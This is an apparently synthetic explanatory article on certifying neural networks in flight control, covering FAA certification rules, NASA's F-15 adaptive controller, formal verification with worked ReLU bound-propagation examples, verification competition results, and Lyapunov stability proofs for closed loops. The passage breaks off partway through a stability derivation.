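# Certifying fixed and continually learning neural networks, and what Lyapunov stability arguments can prove

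## What certification asks, and what it means for a network to be fixed or to keep learning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the function gives roughly the right outputs on a large set of examples, rather than deriving the weights from physical principles. Certification is an authority's acceptance, based on evidence, that a system is safe for its stated use. Where a wrong output could kill someone, as in an aircraft's flight controls, a system normally needs certification before anyone may rely on it.

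Certification practice developed around products that stay the same after approval. A fixed-weight network, whose weights the developers freeze before use, fits this practice fairly well because it remains one function that people can study for as long as they like. An online learner is a network that keeps changing its weights or structure while it operates, so it can become a different function with every update.

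Aviation engineers ran into this difference early because they had a good reason to want networks that keep learning in flight. In the NASA report *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight-control failures in the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. A controller that could relearn how to fly a damaged aircraft within seconds might save some flights like those, but it might also learn the wrong thing and crash an undamaged one.

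### What an approving authority wants

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority for civil aircraft. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires a company seeking approval for a design to show that the design meets every applicable requirement, and to tell the FAA how it showed this. The company submits test reports, computations and the "type design", which is the set of drawings, specifications and other data that define the product. The FAA then does its own inspections and tests. Unless the FAA authorises it, nobody may change the aircraft or any part of it between the time the company shows compliance and the FAA's test. An airworthiness approval later certifies that an individual aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

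Certification therefore requires a stated requirement, evidence that exists before the product enters service, and a product in service that is the same one the evidence covers. An online learner makes all three harder to satisfy, most visibly the third. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to an approved design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major (noise and emissions have categories of their own), and a major change needs new data and a new showing of compliance. If each update to the network's weights counted as a design change, many updates would be major, because learning in a flight controller is meant to alter how the aircraft responds. Updates can happen several times a second, which is too often to apply for approval of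 each one.

The obvious solution is to make the learning rule part of the approved design. Weight updates would then count as normal operation, much as an ordinary autopilot's internal values change throughout a flight without making it a new autopilot. This seems reasonable, and nothing in the rules just described clearly forbids it. The FAA can also write special conditions for a novel feature that existing standards don't cover. But the evidence would then have to cover every set of weights the rule could produce from the data it might receive.

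Engineers call the work of producing this evidence verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets a stated requirement, and validation shows that it was the right system to build. A requirement for a network can be as ordinary as a limit on its error. Mackall and colleagues give a sample specification for a network that estimates aerodynamic quantities. It limits the error in any one quantity to 15 percent and requires the average error to be below 5 percent.

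*Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a later NASA paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, says that software in the field must behave as it did in verification testing. The paper is discussing DO-178B, the industry guidance that the FAA then used for airborne software (DO-178C followed in 2011). It also reports that an engineer named Santhanam objected to calling learning software non-deterministic, because it does the same thing every time if given the same inputs and starting conditions. That is correct but of limited help, because no two flights supply the same inputs, and a pilot may have to restart the learner in mid-air from whatever state it is in. For Jacklin and colleagues, the real problems are to prove that learning converges, that it converges fast enough to be useful, and that it stays stable on the way.

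*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reviewed 25 guideline topics from DO-178B and identified six as harder for adaptive software than for conventional software. These were the performance requirements, detailed software requirements, verification plan, test cases, certification plan and life-cycle records. The last two are harder partly because the first four are. The remaining topics, including source code and configuration records, were no harder than usual. Requirements for a conventional controller can specify a value for standard measures of how far it is from instability. At the time, nobody had agreed on equivalent measures for learning controllers, and the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) gives a more general reason for the difficulty.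 Standards of this kind work well in conservative fields, where they capture experience with earlier systems, but seem likely to work less well where new designs arrive faster than experience accumulates.

### Weights, training, inference and the closed loop

The basic unit of a network is a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

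$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ are the weights and $f$ is the curve. In the NASA network described below, $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Neurons in one layer pass their outputs to neurons in the next, and the last layer gives the network's output.

Training is the search for good weights. In its most common form, the designers have a set of inputs with the correct output for each, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Inference is the use of the network's current weights to compute outputs from new inputs. In service, a fixed-weight network only performs inference. Mackall and colleagues describe the deployed weights as a "fixed, read-only version" of the trained ones, and because their network also has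 no internal memory, the same input always gives the same output.

An online learner runs inference and learning side by side. Jacklin and colleagues write the general update rule, which nearly all such learners share in one form or another, roughly as

$$W_{k+1} = W_k + K e_k$$

where $W_k$ is the set of weights (or other parameters) at step $k$, $e_k$ is a learning error, typically the gap between what the sensors measured and what the model predicted, and $K$ is the learning gain, which sets how strongly each error moves the weights.

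A system can change its behaviour without being an online learner. Many aircraft use gain scheduling, in which engineers work out several sets of controller settings beforehand and the flight computer picks among them based on conditions such as airspeed and altitude. For certification purposes this is a fixed system, because every setting exists before take-off and engineers can test each one at the condition it was made for.

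A flight controller also sits in a closed loop with the aircraft. It compares the desired motion with the motion the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to shrink the difference. The aircraft responds, the sensors take new measurements, and the cycle repeats many times a second. If the controller reacts too strongly, it over-corrects, and each later correction can overshoot by more than the last. A network could therefore meet a 15 percent error limit on every input and still be part of an unstable loop. An online learner adds a second loop around this one, since the weights affect the aircraft's motion and the motion supplies the data for the next change of weights.

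### The F-15 system

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put a fixed network and a learning network on one aircraft, a heavily modified F-15B fighter. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes four parts. The first is a network that engineers trained on wind-tunnel data, with weights that stay fixed for the whole flight. It supplies baseline aerodynamic coefficients, which state how much force or turning moment results from, say, one more degree of nose-up angle or tail deflection. The second is a parameter-identification algorithm, conventional software with no neural network, which estimates the actual coefficients from sensor data in real time. The third is an online learner called a Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), a type of self-organising network. It stores the difference between the estimates and the baseline, and can retrieve it when the aircraft returns to similar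 conditions. The fourth is the controller, which adds the stored correction to the baseline and adjusts its feedback settings to suit the result. Mackall and colleagues report that it recomputes these settings ten times a second.

In the summer 2003 flights, the team used only part of this design. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, explains that the DCS ran and recorded its corrections but did not pass them to the controller. The flights are therefore evidence about what the system could identify, but not evidence that the aircraft would have been stable if the corrections had reached the controller.

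Williams-Hayes also reports that the fixed network was trained on data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until after the 1999 flights, in which the pitch handling had been poor. When the project resumed in 2001, the team kept the wrong network to test whether the identification algorithm and the DCS would detect the error. For one important coefficient (pitching moment against angle of attack), the estimated correction was more than half the baseline value. Fixed weights had made the network's outputs repeatable but not correct, and checks against its training data would not have caught the error.

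### With a teacher or without one

Whether a network keeps learning in service is separate from whether it has a teacher signal, which is a measured error or a correct answer that shows how wrong the network's output was. Learning with a teacher signal is usually called supervised learning, and learning without one is called unsupervised learning. An unsupervised learner has only the data, and its rule is designed to find regularities in them, for instance by grouping similar inputs.

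Mackall and colleagues distinguish networks in two ways on the opening page of their report proper. Networks are supervised or unsupervised depending on how they are trained, and static or dynamic depending on whether they learn in operation. But the same page defines online learning neural networks (OLNN) as networks that learn from regularities "without a teacher; therefore, OLNN adapt or change during operation". The "therefore" does not follow, because a network can learn without a teacher on the ground and never change again, and it can also learn in flight from an error signal.

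All four combinations exist:

| | Learns with a teacher signal | Learns without a teacher signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in operation** | The F-15's pre-trained network, trained on known coefficients and then frozen | A self-organising map that groups a stored data set, with its weights frozen afterwards |
| **Learns in operation** | The network in the second-generation F-15 system, which adjusts itself from feedback errors | The DCS in the first-generation F-15 system |

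Teuvo Kohonen developed the self-organising map in the early 1980s to display complicated data on a flat grid. For each sample, the algorithm finds the grid point whose weights are closest to the sample, then moves the weights of that point and its neighbours slightly closer to it. Mackall and colleagues describe learning steps that shrink as training goes on, and a check on the finished map that looks up the nearest point for each sample. Neither the training nor the check uses correct answers, and the user doesn't have to keep training the map.

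For the second-generation F-15 system, NASA planned a network that works directly on the feedback errors, which are the differences between the controller's target motion and the aircraft's actual motion. These errors are a slightly indirect training signal because they show that the aircraft is responding wrongly, but not what the network should have output. They can still be measured, and they should shrink if learning goes well.

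The DCS fits its category less neatly than the 2002 report implies. Darrah, Taylor and Skias give its learning rules in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. As in Kohonen's rules, stored points move towards incoming data, and no term measures an error in the network's output. But in the F-15 the incoming data include corrections that the identification algorithm has already computed, and the DCS learns only from those that pass a validity test. These corrections could fairly be called a form of supervision, although the learning rule does not use them that way.

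Mackall and colleagues' central claim is that a pre-trained network is easier to verify than "an unsupervised NN", because with fixed weights one can compute the expected output within an acceptable margin of error. This is very likely true of the F-15's two networks. But those networks are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in two ways, and Mackall and colleagues attribute the benefits of both differences to the fixed weights.

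If a network's weights are frozen, an engineer can compute an output today and know that the same computation will hold in service. Judging whether that output is right also requires a teacher, meaning a source of correct outputs to compare it with. A frozen self-organising map gives entirely repeatable outputs, but nobody can say that one of them is 5 percent wrong, because nobody ever specified a right one. An online learner driven by feedback errors has a running measure of its error but no final function to examine. A fair test of the benefit of freezing would therefore compare fixed and learning networks that both have a teacher or both lack one. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps freezing distinct from supervision in its current terms, "learned" and "learning", which separate systems purely by whether they change in operation.

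### Lyapunov's direct method

Engineers cannot list in advance the outputs of a controller that changes in flight, so they often try to prove that the system heads back to where it should be after a disturbance. Mackall and colleagues write that the F-15 project planned to use this kind of proof, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

Some notation first. The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as how far the aircraft's pitch angle and pitch rate are from their desired values. A digital system moves in steps, by some rule $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$. An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves alone, and by convention it sits at $x = 0$. One could try to show that the system returns to zero by solving the rule for every possible starting state, but for nonlinear systems that is rarely possible. The direct method avoids solving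 anything. It needs a function $V(x)$ that acts as a measure of distance from the equilibrium, and a demonstration that every step makes $V$ smaller. Mackall and colleagues list five properties for a verifier to check:

- $V$ is continuous and has continuous first partial derivatives over the domain, the set of states under study.
- $V$ is strictly positive everywhere except at the equilibrium.
- $V$ is zero at the equilibrium.
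- $V$ approaches infinity as the state goes to infinity.
- The first difference, $\Delta V = V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k)$, is strictly negative in the domain except at the equilibrium.

Because $V$ is zero where the system should be and positive everywhere else, it is like a bowl with its lowest point there. The negative difference means that the state always moves downhill. The condition at infinity is needed because without it the bowl can flatten out far from the centre, and with two or more state variables the state can then drift outward forever while $V$ keeps falling.

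Take the simplest possible case, a single number that halves at every step: $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$. Try $V(x) = x^2$. It is smooth, it is positive except at zero, it is zero at zero, and it grows without limit. For the difference,

$$\Delta V = (0.5x)^2 - x^2 = 0.25x^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2$$

which is negative for every $x$ except zero. Each step removes 75 percent of $V$. Starting from $x = 8$, the state goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and $V$ goes 64, 16, 4, 1. In this case anyone can see the answer without the method, but the argument never used the solution, only the rule for a single step. That is why it carries over to systems that nobody can solve.

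Stability comes in several grades, and what a proof guarantees depends on which one it establishes. An equilibrium is *stable* if the state can be kept as close to it as we like by starting close enough. Formally, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a state starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. The state need not return to the equilibrium. Under the rule $x_{k+1} = -x_k$, a state that starts at 3 alternates between 3 and −3 forever. $V = x^2$ never changes, so the equilibrium at 0 is stable in this sense. An aircraft that rocked gently for the rest of its flight would also meet this definition.

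An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every state that starts near enough converges to it. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states that converge to it. For the rule $x_{k+1} = x_k^3$, the same $V$ gives $\Delta V = x^6 - x^2$, which is negative only when $x$ is nonzero and between −1 and 1. A state that starts at 0.9 converges to 0, but one that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.33, then 2.36, and grows without bound. An equilibrium is *globally asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every starting state converges to it, as in the halving example.

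The five properties together prove the global grade of stability only if the domain is the whole space. On a smaller domain the guarantee is local, and it may not cover the whole domain, because a state near the edge can leave while $V$ is still falling. The guarantee can safely be claimed for the largest set of the form $V(x) \le c$ that fits entirely inside the domain. If a proof shows only that $V$ never rises, rather than that it falls as the fifth property requires, it establishes only plain stability.

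What a Lyapunov proof establishes also depends on what $x$ stands for. Mackall and colleagues describe a Lyapunov function in their glossary as an optimisation objective that every learning step decreases until it reaches a local minimum. The state there is the network's weights, and in their checklist the verifier likewise examines stability proofs "for the adapting algorithm". Such a proof can show that learning settles, but not that the weights settle on good values, since a local minimum can be a poor one, or how the aircraft behaves in the meantime. A proof about the aircraft needs a $V$ that includes the aircraft's motion.

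## How a network with fixed weights is verified

A true statement about a fixed-weight network stays true, because the function never changes. Write the network as $f_W$, where $W$ stands for all its weights. Most requirements that engineers can verify have the form

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ in } X,\quad f_W(x) \text{ lies in } Y$$

where $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ is a set of acceptable outputs. If an engineer proves such a statement before the network enters service, the proof holds for as long as $W$ does. Tests keep their value for the same reason. Engineers can rerun a failed test while they look for the cause, and they don't have to keep repeating the ones that passed.

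*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), part of NASA's more recent certification work, concentrates on fixed-weight networks, which it calls static models. Developers may retrain on data collected in service, but they then replace the old model with a new static one, and the old model's proofs don't apply to the new one.

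### The checks NASA listed in 2002

Mackall and colleagues recommend checking the F-15's fixed network mostly through tests, with some calculus. Engineers list the network's outputs and compare each one with the valid range for that coefficient. If an output falls outside its range, the designers can clip it, replacing it with the nearest limit. Clipping keeps every output in range, but a clipped value can still be wrong, so the engineers also test the clipped points and their neighbours.

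Sensitivity analysis measures how much a network's output changes when an input changes slightly. For a network with several inputs and outputs, these rates of change, or slopes, form a table called the Jacobian matrix. In one demonstration, Mackall and colleagues trained a small network on 656 points from a surface with two smooth areas and a sharp step between them, as an aircraft's data might show near the speed of sound. The slopes were low in the smooth areas and high at the step, where Mackall and colleagues advise a closer look. They also suggest that engineers can run fewer tests by treating a fairly large area around a test point as correct if the output there is right and the slope is low. This assumes the network's output has no abrupt changes nearby, which the slope at one point cannot establish.

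Engineers also test the trained network on data kept out of training and expect errors about as large as those on the training data. But the test data can be far from independent of the training data, as the sample tables for the F-15 network show. The test angles lie midway between training angles, and the "correct" coefficients for them are, to within rounding, averages of the neighbouring training values. This test is useful for checking that the network interpolates smoothly within one database, but it adds no new evidence about the aircraft.

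A low average error can also mislead. One training run stopped with apparent success after 100 iterations because the target values were so small that the error fell below the software's default threshold before the network had learned them.

Finally, engineers confirm that loading the weights didn't change them. This matters because the F-15 network existed in several versions, including Ada, C and Matlab, and a test result for one particular $W$ doesn't cover a copy with a wrong digit.

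The project also planned to test how much error in the network the aircraft could tolerate. At two flight conditions, engineers were to shift each of the eight inputs in small steps (angle of attack, for instance, by up to 2 degrees either way). They were also to double and halve three of the main coefficients, and the aircraft had to keep acceptable flying qualities throughout. These tests are a sensible complement to checking the network itself, because they provide a basis for the accuracy requirement.

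### From test points to whole regions

All of these checks sample points. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs takes ten billion tests and still leaves the points in between untested. Formal verification instead reasons about all the points in a region at once. An engineer specifies an input region $X$ and an output property, and a program called a verifier looks for an input in $X$ that breaks the property. It returns either such an input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time before finding either.

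Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Bound propagation starts from the limits of $X$ and computes limits on each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. These limits must contain every value the neuron can take for inputs in $X$, but they can be wider than necessary. If the limits at the output satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If they don't, and the verifier has no counterexample, branch-and-bound splits the problem into smaller pieces, where the limits are usually tighter, and the verifier tries again on each piece, splitting further if needed.

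A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show both techniques. Its neurons use the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

$$u = 1 - \text{ReLU}(0.8x + 1) + \text{ReLU}(0.8x - 1), \qquad -5 \le x \le 5$$

Suppose $x$ is a system's distance from its desired state, $u$ is the command to an actuator, and the actuator accepts commands between −1.5 and 1.5. The property to verify is that $u$ never leaves that range.

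The simplest form of bound propagation uses plain intervals. As $x$ runs from −5 to 5, $0.8x + 1$ runs from −3 to 5, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 5. Over the same range, $0.8x - 1$ runs from −5 to 3, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The smallest possible $u$ is then $1 - 5 + 0 = -4$, and the largest is $1 - 0 + 3 = 4$. These limits are valid but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent even though they share an input. For $u$ to reach −4, the first neuron would have to output 5, which requires $x = 5$, and the second would have to output 0, which requires $x \le 1.25$.

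So the verifier splits. A ReLU neuron is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. The first neuron switches on at $x = -1.25$ and the second at $x = 1.25$, which divides the region into three pieces:

| Values of $x$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Network reduces to | Range of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −1.25 | off | off | $u = 1$ | 1 |
| −1.25 to 1.25 | on | off | $u = -0.8x$ | −1 to 1 |
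| 1.25 to 5 | on | on | $u = -1$ | −1 |

The remaining combination, with the first neuron off and the second on, is impossible because $x$ would have to be both below −1.25 and above 1.25. The exact range of $u$ is therefore −1 to 1, and the property holds. If the actuator had accepted only −0.9 to 0.9, the verifier could have returned $x = 2$ as a counterexample, because $u = 1 - 2.6 + 0.6 = -1$.

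Splitting gives the exact answer only when both neurons are also written in terms of $x$, so that the two $0.8x$ terms cancel. On the right-hand piece, plain intervals put the first neuron between 2 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, which still allows $u$ to be anywhere from −4 to 2. Practical verifiers therefore carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals.

They can do so even before the first split. If a neuron's input $z$ lies somewhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$, its output lies between two straight lines:

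$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h(z - l)}{h - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. An upper limit on $u$ needs the lower line for the first neuron, which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for the second:

$$u \;\le\; 1 - \alpha(0.8x + 1) + (0.3x + 1.5) \;=\; 2.5 - \alpha + (0.3 - 0.8\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound reaches 4 at $x = 5$, which is no better than plain intervals. With $\alpha = 0.375$, the $x$ term vanishes and the upper bound falls to 2.125. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of −2.125, so proving that the output stays within an actuator range of −2.5 to 2.5 would need no splitting.

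The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification contest in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes automatically and then adds the constraints from each split to the bounds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best entrants seem to be converging on this combination of linear bounds and branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. Verifiers can split either the input region or the on/off states of individual neurons. Splitting the input region works well for networks with only a few inputs, but less well for images, which have thousands.

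The F-15's network used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that can't be split into a finite number of exactly linear pieces. Verifiers can still bound the curve between straight lines and divide it into smaller sections until the bounds are tight enough. α,β-CROWN supports the hyperbolic tangent, among other functions.

### Why some cases take too long

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns. Two neurons gave four patterns, one of them impossible, and three hundred could give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers avoid checking most patterns by discarding whole groups at once, but probably no method can always do this quickly, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows only as a fixed power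 of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can quickly find an input that breaks the property.

To see why it is as hard as anything in NP, consider the problem known as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

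$$\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

equals 1 if the clause fails ($a = 0$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$) and 0 otherwise. Adding one such neuron for each clause gives a total that is zero only when the whole formula holds. The inputs could cheat by taking values such as 0.5, so each variable $x$ also needs a penalty, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether both totals can be zero at once has solved the formula.

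Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness proof in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test networks based on the same idea. The set's creator knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so the networks can expose verifiers that give wrong answers.

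NP-completeness describes the worst case, and networks in practical use don't normally encode logic puzzles. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by rewriting it so that more neurons can be either on or off across the input region.

### ACAS Xu and what verifiers can handle now

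The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small networks. Each has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. The Reluplex paper defines ten properties for these networks. Later work checks four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 cases.

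The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Nine years later, in the 2026 contest, each case had a time limit of 116 seconds, and three verifiers settled all 186 cases, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that never splits, settled 92.

The 47 counterexamples mean that a stated property fails in about a quarter of the cases. Testing at sampled points might easily have missed some of these failures. The failures don't imply that aircraft would have collided, since each property concerns the network's output at one moment, not a whole encounter.

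The 2026 contest's main track had 3,373 cases, of which α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. These are the best results by any single verifier on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
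| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 350 s | 62 of 62 |
| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | about 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting images into 10 classes | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The road-image networks are the largest in the table, yet verifiers settled all but one of their cases, probably in part because they have only five inputs to vary. Image classifiers with thousands of inputs are harder to verify, even though the property usually covers only tiny changes to each pixel. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such cases for six classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, about 5 percent timed out overall, and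 14 percent timed out for one classifier.

Flight-control networks have few inputs and a modest number of neurons, so they are at the easy end of this range. The F-15's network had eight inputs, and each component network used three to five of them. No source here reports a modern verifier's result on it, but its size would probably not prevent verification.

### How far to trust the verifier

The reliability of a computer proof depends on the program that produced it. The contest gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, the organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding agent. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed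 a check, but false proofs are much worse for certification.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the input through the network, but there is no such quick test for a claim that no counterexample exists. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, to identify verifiers that wrongly report a proof. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

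The competition entrant SobolBox shows why the distinction between testing and proof matters. It searches by sampling and reports that a property holds when its search suggests so. In 2025, under the stricter of two scoring rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from SobolBox and seven from the other six entrants combined.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers store only a limited number of digits. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they specified a single version of the reference software and created a separate category for borderline counterexamples, those within 0.0001 of breaking the property. They acknowledge that these changes make the results repeatable but don't solve the rounding problem.

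The same issue arises in aircraft. The specification that Mackall and colleagues reproduce calls for a digital approximation to the hyperbolic tangent, so the flight software did not compute exactly the function that a textbook proof would assume. Developers can use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as the French verifier PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, or they can leave a margin. In the worked example, the proof gives a limit of 1 and the actuator accepts 1.5, so an error in the sixth decimal place can't matter. Either way, the developers have to freeze the arithmetic as well as the weights, or show that any changes in the arithmetic are too small to matter.

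### An aerospace case: predicting when parts wear out

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, supplied the contest with three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component such as a bearing. Each network takes sensor readings over a window of time and outputs a single number. Airlines could use these estimates to service parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and an onboard version could show pilots a part's condition during flight.

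The company wrote three kinds of property. A robustness property limits how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent. A monotonicity property requires the estimate to move consistently with input shifts of 5 to 20 percent in one direction (more wear, for example, should not mean a longer life). An "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in a stated range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

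In 2026, seven verifiers settled all 62 cases within the six-hour limit for the whole set, and each found 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Proving or refuting a well-stated property is therefore routine for networks of this size. Each counterexample is a specific input that an engineer can examine to decide whether to retrain the network or correct an unrealistic property.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around individual points, which a script picks at random from the test data. A proof for one point covers every input in a region around it, but the regions together don't cover the whole input space, so the coverage is narrower than a reader might infer from the totals. Collins Aerospace presents the networks as a realistic example for future avionics, not as a product that any authority has approved.

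### What a proof about fixed weights leaves open

A verifier checks only the property that the engineer gives it. In the worked example, the property was that $u$ stays between −1.5 and 1.5. A network that outputs $-u$ instead still has a range of −1 to 1, so the same proof succeeds. But if positive commands increase $x$, this reversed network pushes a positive $x$ further from zero, whereas the original pushes it back. Engineers could add a property about the sign of $u$, but they mainly want to know whether the controlled system returns to zero, and that depends on the closed loop.

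The component-life networks have a similar gap. A network that returned 500 hours for every input would satisfy the robustness properties, and also the monotonicity properties if they permit equal values. The if-then properties would probably rule it out, but only for the input ranges that someone had specified. Engineers often choose a network because they can't write down the function they want, so they rarely have a complete requirement. Agogino and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about the data as well as the network, including whether the data are representative, accurate and complete. They leave open how much evidence would be enough for a system of a given criticality.

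The proof also covers only inputs in $X$. The training data for the F-15's network covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6, with no landing configuration. Software in front of the network forced every input into its permitted range, so at 1,000 feet the network received an altitude of 5,000. Any bound on the output that holds within the permitted ranges therefore holds for every possible input, because the network never receives a value outside them. But at 1,000 feet the output is for an aircraft 4,000 feet higher. Mackall and colleagues also warn against setting these ranges carelessly. If an aircraft has to operate in Death Valley, where the ground is below sea level, an altitude range starting at zero would exclude real flights.

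Agogino and colleagues use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a network, it describes the inputs for which the developers design its behaviour. The documented domain can match real conditions well at approval but less well later, as sensors age, operators fly new routes, and manufacturers change parts. If an airline fitted bearings made of a different alloy, the same vibration readings might correspond to a different remaining life. The network's estimates would then be wrong, even though every theorem about it would still be true. A check on input ranges might not detect the problem, because the inputs could stay within the approved region.

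This kind of drift is the main argument for letting a network keep learning. The proofs in this section relate the network's inputs to its outputs, and do not cover changes in what the inputs mean. Detecting such a change requires comparing the outputs with fresh measurements. In the F-15 system, the identification algorithm made this comparison.

A fixed network can be wrong even if the world doesn't change after training. The F-15's fixed network learned from data for the wrong engine nozzles, but it would very likely have passed all the checks above, and an authority could have certified it on that evidence.

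## Lyapunov functions for a control loop with fixed weights

A proof that limits a controller's output doesn't limit what the controlled system does. Suppose the small network from the worked example, and then its reversed copy, controls a system that moves in steps by the rule

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$$

With no control, the state's distance from zero grows by 20 percent at every step. While $x$ is between −1.25 and 1.25, the original network outputs $-0.8x$, so the next state is $0.4x$ and the distance shrinks by 60 percent. The reversed network outputs $0.8x$ in that range, so the distance doubles. Starting from 0.01, the state then passes 1.25 on the seventh step and keeps growing, even though every command stays between −1 and 1.

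A stability proof therefore has to cover the network together with the system it controls, which control engineers call the plant. Write the plant's rule as $f(x, u)$ and the network as $\pi(x)$. The closed loop is then

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k)) = g(x_k)$$

Because the weights don't change, $g$ is a single function, and Lyapunov's direct method applies to it.

### The condition on the loop

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the discrete-time condition in a form that a network verifier can check. It concerns a set of states $S$ that contains the equilibrium. As before, $V$ has to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and there are two further requirements:

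- If $x$ is in $S$, the next state $g(x)$ is in $S$ too.
- For some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$.

After $k$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^k$ times its starting value, so every trajectory that starts in $S$ converges to the equilibrium. $S$ therefore lies inside the region of attraction.

Without the first requirement, a falling $V$ isn't enough. Suppose $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$ falls on every step that starts in the square where both variables are between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 1) to (5, 0) cuts $V$ from 100 to 25 but lands far outside the square.

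For the example loop, try $V = x^2$. By symmetry, positive $x$ is enough. Up to 1.25 the next state is $0.4x$, so each step removes 84 percent of $V$. Above 1.25 the network is saturated, meaning that its output has reached its limit of −1. The next state is then $1.2x - 1$, and

$$\Delta V = (1.2x-1)^2 - x^2 = 0.44\,(x-5)\left(x-\tfrac{5}{11}\right)$$

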